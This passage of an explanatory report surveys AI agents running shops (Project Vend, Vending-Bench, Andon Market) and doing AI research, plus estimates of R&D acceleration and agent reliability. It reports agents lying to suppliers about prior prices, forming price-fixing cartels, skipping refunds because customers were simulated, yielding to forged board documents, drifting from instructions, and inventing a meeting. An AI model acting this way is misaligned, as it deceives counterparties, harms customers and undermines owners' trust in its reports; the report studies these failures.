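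Companies had to establish driverless service city by city, and some unusual situations remained difficult long after ordinary driving was safe. The optimistic forecasts, by contrast, seem to have treated driving as a skill that a machine either has or lacks. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its taxis were driving more than four million miles a week. That is about 200 million a year, or roughly one in every 14,000 miles that Americans drive.

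## Running a small business for months

A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and traffic law rules out much of what the car might do on the way. A shop owner can state a goal just as briefly, but "make money" leaves open what to stock, whom to trust, when to refuse a customer and when to change course. Since 2025, researchers have been handing these decisions to agents, which are models that work through many steps, using tools and choosing each step themselves. The bank balance gives an exact score, but much more slowly than an ARC-AGI-3 game does. A shop may take weeks to sell off a bad purchase, and the balance doesn't show which decision caused the loss.

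### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without the agent knowing. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the agent had tools for keeping notes.

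The agent was good at finding products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It also refused requests for harmful substances. But it missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

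Customers often talked the model into discounts, and it gave some items away. It offered Anthropic staff 25% off, even though they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced a plan to end discount codes, then went back to offering them within days. After someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it began taking orders for metal cubes and quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying cubes that it then sold at a loss.

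On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which it was told that the episode was an April Fool's joke. It then returned to normal, but Anthropic couldn't establish what had caused the confusion.

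The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for this work. Many customers were trying to make the agent misbehave, so the test was harsher than running most shops would be. But similar problems appeared outside that office. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff, and that they often put pleasing customers first.

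### Procedures and a supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a much healthier business with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. After Anthropic made several changes, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | Not measured separately |
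| Customer records, visible purchase costs and better web research | The research tools "helped a lot" |
| A procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them | Among the most useful changes; prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became realistic |
| A supervising agent, Seymour Cash | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
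| A separate agent for branded merchandise | Many of its products made a profit, and the first agent could concentrate on food and drink |

The supervisor was supposed to impose discipline. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic sometimes found in the morning that the supervisor and its subordinate had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so the supervisor tended to miss what its subordinate missed. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the supervisor.

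Because the changes overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. The agent still had to check with a person before paying for anything.

The staff found other ways to mislead it. One employee proposed that the shop fix a price now for onions in January. The supervisor drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price changed. At 80 cents a pound, the shop would have owed $60. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures, and the agents dropped the plan. Another time, an employee named Mihir suggested naming the supervisor "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". The agent announced that Mihir was now the actual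 chief executive.

Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. One reporter forged documents in which the company's board suspended the supervisor's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the journalists got the machine to give away its entire stock and it went bankrupt. A new employee might also have believed the documents, but would probably have phoned the owner before giving everything away.

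### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation, where every model can face the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was simple, but results varied widely between runs of the same model. A run could go wrong when a model misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and the model rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so running out of room for text didn't explain them.

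Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor to Vending-Bench. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for one year. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, and the model's instructions state that nothing else counts.

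The table gives average balances as of 24 September 2026. Andon Labs ran each model five or six times. The scores without a spread come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
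| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |

The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is far smaller than the spread in either model's scores, so the test can't show which is better. But progress over longer periods is clear. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 was well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro early in 2026. By September, the best score was nearly twice Opus 4.6's.

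General ability doesn't seem to be enough. Fable 5.1 was one of the two leading models on Epoch AI's staff tasks, yet it earned about a third as much as Astra here. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's balance. That figure is not the result of a person playing through the year.

In FoodTruck Bench, a smaller simulation by a single developer, models run a food truck. The scores depend on the developer's assumptions about customers and costs, so they are weak evidence about real businesses. Vending-Bench has a similar limitation because Andon Labs writes the rules, runs the models and publishes the scores.

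### Hard bargaining and deceit

The newer models are no longer too generous in the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number.

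In the Arena version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games and broke 11 truces with competitors. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it in the same run. In further simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

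Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Honesty does not always reduce earnings, though, because Astra made the most money and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Models may also behave worse when they can tell that no real person will suffer. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip paying one refund because the customers were part of the simulation.

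### Shops with rent and staff

Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made nearly all the decisions about stock, design and hiring, while people signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but persuaded one of its two employees to come in at the last minute.

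Luna then ordered too many candles, left price tags off products and told callers that it had ordered tea, which the shop didn't sell, according to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the shop had soon lost about $13,000 and needed to make about $500 a day to break even. The shop was still losing money in September, when Slashdot relayed an account of a visit during which there were no customers.

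The best-documented mistake concerns an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs prompted it, months later, to search its memory for existing policies. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In July, when Luna had moved to Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

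These losses are weaker evidence against the agent than they appear. Rent alone is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, and many small shops run by people fail. The founders never expected much profit. Without a comparison to a human manager running a similar shop on the same budget, nobody can tell how much of the loss is due to Luna's decisions.

Results from other real businesses are also hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives an encouraging account of a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona, but it appeared only two weeks after Mona took over. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and try to sell to real customers. Eight of the businesses listed in December 2026, including a service for printing funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142.

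### What the agents lacked

Few of these failures came simply from missing knowledge. Most human shopkeepers wouldn't know about the onion law either, and a model trained on much of the internet could probably have described it if asked. The agents didn't suspect that such a contract might need checking. A procedure can require a legal check on every unusual contract, but the agent still has to notice which ones are unusual.

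Memory was a more persistent problem. Luna's attendance policy was no use when the agent didn't look for it, and the agent running the first shop decided to stop offering discounts but was offering them again within days. Notes and customer records help, but the agent has to recognise when an old note matters. A larger context window wouldn't necessarily fix that, since breakdowns in the original Vending-Bench weren't linked to when the window filled up.

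The discounts, the disputed vote and the forged board documents all show that the agent was easy to persuade. In each case, it accepted a claim from someone who stood to gain or was plainly joking. Stronger instructions reduced the discounts but gave little protection against a trick nobody had anticipated.

The simulated cartels and refused refunds had a different cause. The models understood the rules and nobody had deceived them, but they pursued the stated goal in ways most owners would forbid if they thought to mention them. An owner who says "make money" also expects the manager to obey the law, keep customers' trust and avoid embarrassing the company. Vending-Bench 2 makes this worse because the model is told that only the balance counts, so the results reflect both how models follow a bad specification and how they would act under a better one.

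### Better training or a harder problem

Anthropic suspects that many of its shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions as "a friend who just wants to be nice" would. It had earlier suggested that reinforcement learning could reward sound business decisions instead. A less optimistic explanation is that pursuing loosely defined goals with slow feedback is a harder kind of problem, which better training on other tasks won't solve.

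The simulation results mostly support Anthropic's explanation on buying, pricing and bargaining. Grok's best score rose from $35 to $10,537 within a few model versions, which would be surprising if poor trading were a fixed limit of language models. But a program calculates the balance in a simulation, and a developer can rerun the same simulated year as often as it likes. Real shops don't offer that kind of practice, and their results have improved less clearly.

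Making models less eager to please hasn't made them reliable judges of what an owner wants. In simulations, Fable 5 fixed prices and looked for reasons to skip refunds, but it excused an employee who opened a real shop an hour and a half late. Making the model more or less nice would not correct both faults, because it was too hard on customers and too soft on staff. The improvement since 2025 is good evidence that training can produce a competent trader, but much weaker evidence that it can teach an agent everything an owner expects without saying so when telling it to "make money".

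## AI research and the choice of what to pursue

The agents that ran shops could at least check a bank balance to see how they were doing, but AI research gives that kind of feedback for only part of the work. A researcher who wants a training program to run faster can time the new version. There is no similarly quick test for whether speed was the right thing to work on, when to give up on an idea that isn't working, or what a surprising result means. The answers may come years later or never, because nobody finds out where the abandoned ideas would have led. Researchers call skill at these choices "research taste".

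Suppose a researcher devises a new way to detect faults. She tries it on 20 faults and the old method on another 20, and the new method does no better. A program can check that count, but the count doesn't settle whether she should drop the idea. If the new method really catches 60% of faults and the old one 50%, a test this small will show no improvement nearly a third of the time. With 500 faults for each method, that would happen less than once in a thousand tests. The larger test takes more work, so whether to run it depends on how promising she thinks the idea is.

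AI companies are trying to automate both parts, since a model that did AI research well could help to build a better one.

### Six days on two unpublished questions

Most tests of AI systems' research ability use scored tasks, and agents have beaten experts on several of these. Developers have also sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, and reviewers have accepted a few. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that an acceptance proves little. Papers take little effort to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

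Their alternative is the "shadow evaluation". An agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues did this with two NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other called for a detector that warns when a tabular model's input data has shifted away from the data the model was built on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate computing budget and full web access.

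The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in their harness, OpenClaw, which the researchers fixed. Of the 11 coauthors who had made a prediction about this, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews impressed both graders, and both thought the agents' first ideas resembled the graders' own early approaches.

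They still rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the tabular data paper, called its main argument "a huge leap". The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could.

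### Good ideas dropped after weak tests

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | Added caveats when AI reviewers rejected a draft, instead of redesigning the experiments |
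| Failure to backtrack | In the tabular data run, ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, with more than 100 hours left |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finished both runs with more than half the model budget unspent |
| Drift from instructions | Ignored rules on exploration time, and exceeded a page limit that would have disqualified both papers |

Many of the tests that led the agents to drop their best ideas were similar to the one with 20 faults. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, so rejecting ideas on thin evidence left it with the least interesting one. In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

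More feedback didn't help much. The agents could send drafts to several AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and its reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed the serious faults among minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. A capable researcher reading the same reviews would probably have seen that one objection, to the choice of data, undermined the whole paper.

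The agents were honest and careful, but they chose experiments that weren't worth the effort. They dropped marketable claims that their data contradicted, and one caught a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding.

Kirgis and colleagues reran the tabular data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to find out whether the model or the harness had caused the failures. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had little left for testing the chosen one or writing it up. It managed its budget in the opposite way to the first agent, but still ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

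Two questions are a very small sample, and both called for more originality than much of AI research does. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that a project had failed, which may have led one of them to make its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Their coauthors disagree about whether the main failure was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon a first idea.

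These are reasons not to generalise from the study, but they cast little doubt on the two verdicts. A biased grader might reject a borderline paper, but these papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The study's age is the more serious limit. The team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research, and stronger models have come out since.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

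*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of newer public models, including tests on work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

The evaluation task produced two results that are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design could clear the bar without being useful to METR's staff. The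 rating should carry more weight because it is in METR's words, while the statement about usefulness is a journalist's paraphrase. The models' designs had probably become worth considering, but not good enough for a researcher to want to adopt them.

The models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, possibly the same one, in its September tests of Opus 5.5. Scores on such a test are hard to interpret because the ratings come from judgement. A model that disagrees with the raters gets the same score whether it reasoned badly or noticed something they missed. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

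### A doubled pace at Anthropic

AI systems could be poor at choosing research directions and still make research much faster. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide how much of each piece of work to credit to Claude.

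METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR did not rule out a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to data about training and computing power and to results from unreleased models.

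The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it has lasted.

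Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi interprets METR as implying that the case with the redacted evidence is stronger than the published one. METR's own description gives that interpretation less support, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

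METR lists several weaknesses in the published part too. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But the estimate would be too low for the coming year if automating more of the work speeds up progress further.

Other measures of the effect vary widely. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job. The calculation assumes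 that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That may not hold, since maintainers in METR's earlier study rejected AI-written code that worked but was wordy. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

A small experiment avoids these problems by giving everyone the same job. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot, and it compared two models rather than comparing AI with no AI. Participants also didn't choose the goal, since METR had already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

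### Tasks that still need people at OpenAI

*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 post, gives estimates of how often the company's agents finish research tasks alone, for tasks of two lengths.

| Human time the task would take | Agents' success without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also depend on the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Writing such code is engineering, so a lack of research taste can't explain all the failures.

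Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that people had also stepped in on more than half of the AI agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI had announced that month that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a few days under human direction, while people still set the research priorities.

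The company's researchers find the agents useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer to a separate question about giving up staff was 40% of the team. These answers measure how much researchers value the agents, and a researcher might value an agent highly for doing tedious work that was never holding the project back.

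### Why research can speed up while people choose the direction

Anthropic staff told METR in interviews that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary, though likely to grow soon. This suggests that the findings are compatible, because an agent that can run hundreds of experiments but chooses them badly, like the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested, can still be very useful to someone who knows which experiments to run.

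How much an agent helps with a research project depends on how much of the work it can do. A project might take 100 days, with 60 spent building and running experiments and 40 spent choosing them and interpreting the results.

| Speed of the experimental work | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 days | none |
| 3 times faster | 60 days | 1.7 times |
| 10 times faster | 46 days | 2.2 times |
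| Instant | 40 days | 2.5 times |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. It explains how an employee can honestly report working ten times faster on some tasks while the company's overall pace only doubles. It also implies a ceiling, because once the experiments take almost no time, further gains have to come from shortening the 40 days spent choosing and interpreting them.

That ceiling may be less firm than the table suggests, since fast experiments can partly replace good choices. A researcher who can run only one experiment a month needs to pick it carefully, but one who can run a hundred can try the doubtful ideas as well. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes interviews with two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

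The exchange works well when a test that takes little effort gives the right answer, as a timer does in the speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues cite a large automated search by the AI company Prime Intellect, which reported beating its human baseline in that contest. In their own tabular data experiment, by contrast, the agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, faster than a person could have, but its tests were too weak to show whether any of them deserved more work.

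It is therefore important to know how much AI progress comes from improving numbers that a program can measure. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. METR's doubling measures progress on well-defined tasks, so it doesn't show this either.

### Whether research taste can be learned

Some people expect AI systems to learn research taste through training, as they have learned other skills. Researchers can't describe this taste completely, but they couldn't completely describe how to play Go well or interpret a street scene either. A system would need a large number of research choices to learn from, each reliably labelled as good or bad.

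The shadow evaluations don't show that AI reviewers could supply those marks. The reviewers rejected papers that experts also rejected, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. The model's own reviews were also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But a reviewer would have to sort strong papers from weak ones before anyone could trust it as a reward, and even then an agent trained against it might learn to write whatever scores well, as the story-writing model did with its rubric.

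Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough for current models to improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which frontier models played a complex board game and could keep notes on what they learned, but had not improved after 30 games. When Kirgis and colleagues gave Fable 5 the logs of their pilot runs and told it to improve the agents' harness, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same mistake it was supposed to correct.

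Models show some signs of improvement. Goel and colleagues showed in 2025 that training with rubrics can make a model's research plans more appealing to experts, although nobody carried out the plans. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose within a year from clearly below its standard to around that level.

METR had six models work alone on the speedrun, starting from an already fast version and spending up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. People had spent very roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement. The project's maintainer judged that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project and praised one by GPT-5.5, but found many of them unoriginal. The newer models had thus learned to propose ideas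 worth trying, at least in a contest where dozens of earlier improvements served as examples of good ideas.

Training research taste on less settled questions would require labels from another source. Conference decisions are plentiful, but if NeurIPS ran its reviews again, it would reject about half the papers it had accepted. A model trained to predict those decisions would learn partly noise and partly what reviewers currently like. Later influence is a better measure of whether a question was worth asking, but it takes years to become clear and exists only for ideas that somebody pursued.

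## What the cases share and when a decision can be handed over

MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but a physician would always have made the final decision. Driverless taxis make almost all their own decisions, although nobody has fully written down what good driving requires. How well a machine does a task therefore does not always determine how much people let it decide. The table compares all eight cases on performance and autonomy, along with the conditions that might explain the differences.

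| Case | Goal stated? | Results checkable? | Speed of feedback | Errors reversible? | Limits on action written down? | Setting | What the system decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules (MYCIN, Cyc) | Partly | By specialists, who disagree | Days or longer | Sometimes | Partly | Fairly stable | Nothing that affects a patient |
| Go and ARC-AGI | Yes in Go, hidden in ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, by a program | Seconds to a whole game | Yes, by starting again | Yes | Fixed | Every move |
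| Mathematics | Yes, once someone fixes the statement | Yes, if the proof is formal | Minutes to days | Yes | Yes, by the rules of logic | Fixed | Most of the proof, but seldom the problem |
| Software | Partly | Partly, by tests | Minutes for tests, days for review | Usually | Partly | Changes with the project | The code, but not whether a project accepts it |
| Professional work | Partly, in a brief | Partly, by rubrics or experts | Hours to weeks | Usually, before delivery | Partly | Varies by client | A draft |
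| Driving | The destination, but not all of good driving | Crashes yes, courtesy hardly | Immediate for a crash, years for death rates | Often not | Largely, in traffic law | Changing, within a mapped area | Nearly every manoeuvre |
| Running a shop | In a few words | Profit yes, other duties partly | Weeks | Some, at a cost | Few | Changing | Most stock and prices |
| AI research | Partly | Speed and scores yes, the worth of a question no | Hours to years | Mostly, apart from lost time | Partly | Changing | Experiments, but rarely priorities |

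Machines' skill corresponds most closely to the columns on checking and feedback. They have done best in Go and on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A clear goal helps less. "Make money" is about as clear as "win the game", but it comes with much poorer feedback. When errors are reversible, a system can practise by failing, and people can let it act before checking its work.

Eight cases chosen for their interest can't establish a general law, and some of them don't fit the pattern well. Software has fast tests and reversible errors, but code that passed the tests often didn't satisfy maintainers. Driving is a bigger exception, because its errors can kill and its setting keeps changing, yet its machines are the most independent in public use. Waymo compensated by restricting where its cars drove, letting them stop when the software found no acceptable path, and collecting a very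 large record of safe miles.

Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, suggested as a rule of thumb that the better defined and more clearly delimited a problem is, the easier it is to automate, which matches much of the table. He ranked chess as easiest for a machine, then driving, then a few minutes of small talk. Language models have since become fluent at small talk, whose rules are still unwritten, because they could learn from an enormous amount of text written by people. Enough examples can therefore sometimes make up for a missing definition.

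### Why skill is not enough

Suppose two agents each succeed at 80% of their tasks. One always completes eight kinds of task and always fails at two others. The other has an 80% chance of success at every task. An employer can give the first agent the eight kinds it completes and keep the other two, but can't leave the second unsupervised on any task where failure matters.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times. They score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task, and average the scores over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36, although they are equally accurate.

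The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on simulated customer service and general assistant work. Accuracy rose a good deal over that time, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models coped when a tool failed, but many did worse when given the same instruction in different words. The study covers only two benchmarks, and the researchers used just 26 customer service tasks after discarding those with known errors, so the size of the gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability is uncertain. Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the size of that gap. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant because a person reviews its work, but it may be unacceptable where its output takes effect immediately.

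### Small errors over long tasks

More autonomy also means more steps between human checks. If a single failure ruins the result, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

An agent can repair the errors it notices, and then only the unrepaired ones count. The table assumes that the agent makes an error at 1% of steps and that its repairs cause no new problems.

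| Share of errors repaired | Errors left per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant risk would then predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks,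 but people still completed more than 20% of them. People may be better at repairing errors, but the data also mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success rate against task length can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard one 50% of the time. If half the tasks at each length are easy, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. With a constant 70% chance of getting through each hour, the last two figures would be 49% and 34%. The agent's risk of failure appears to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task, because most of the long tasks it completes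 are easy ones.

Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate these explanations. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's older data, the results for five leading models suggested that the risk of failure rises during a task. In newer data, the result depended on how the human times had been obtained. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be verified with either dataset, so it remains unclear whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

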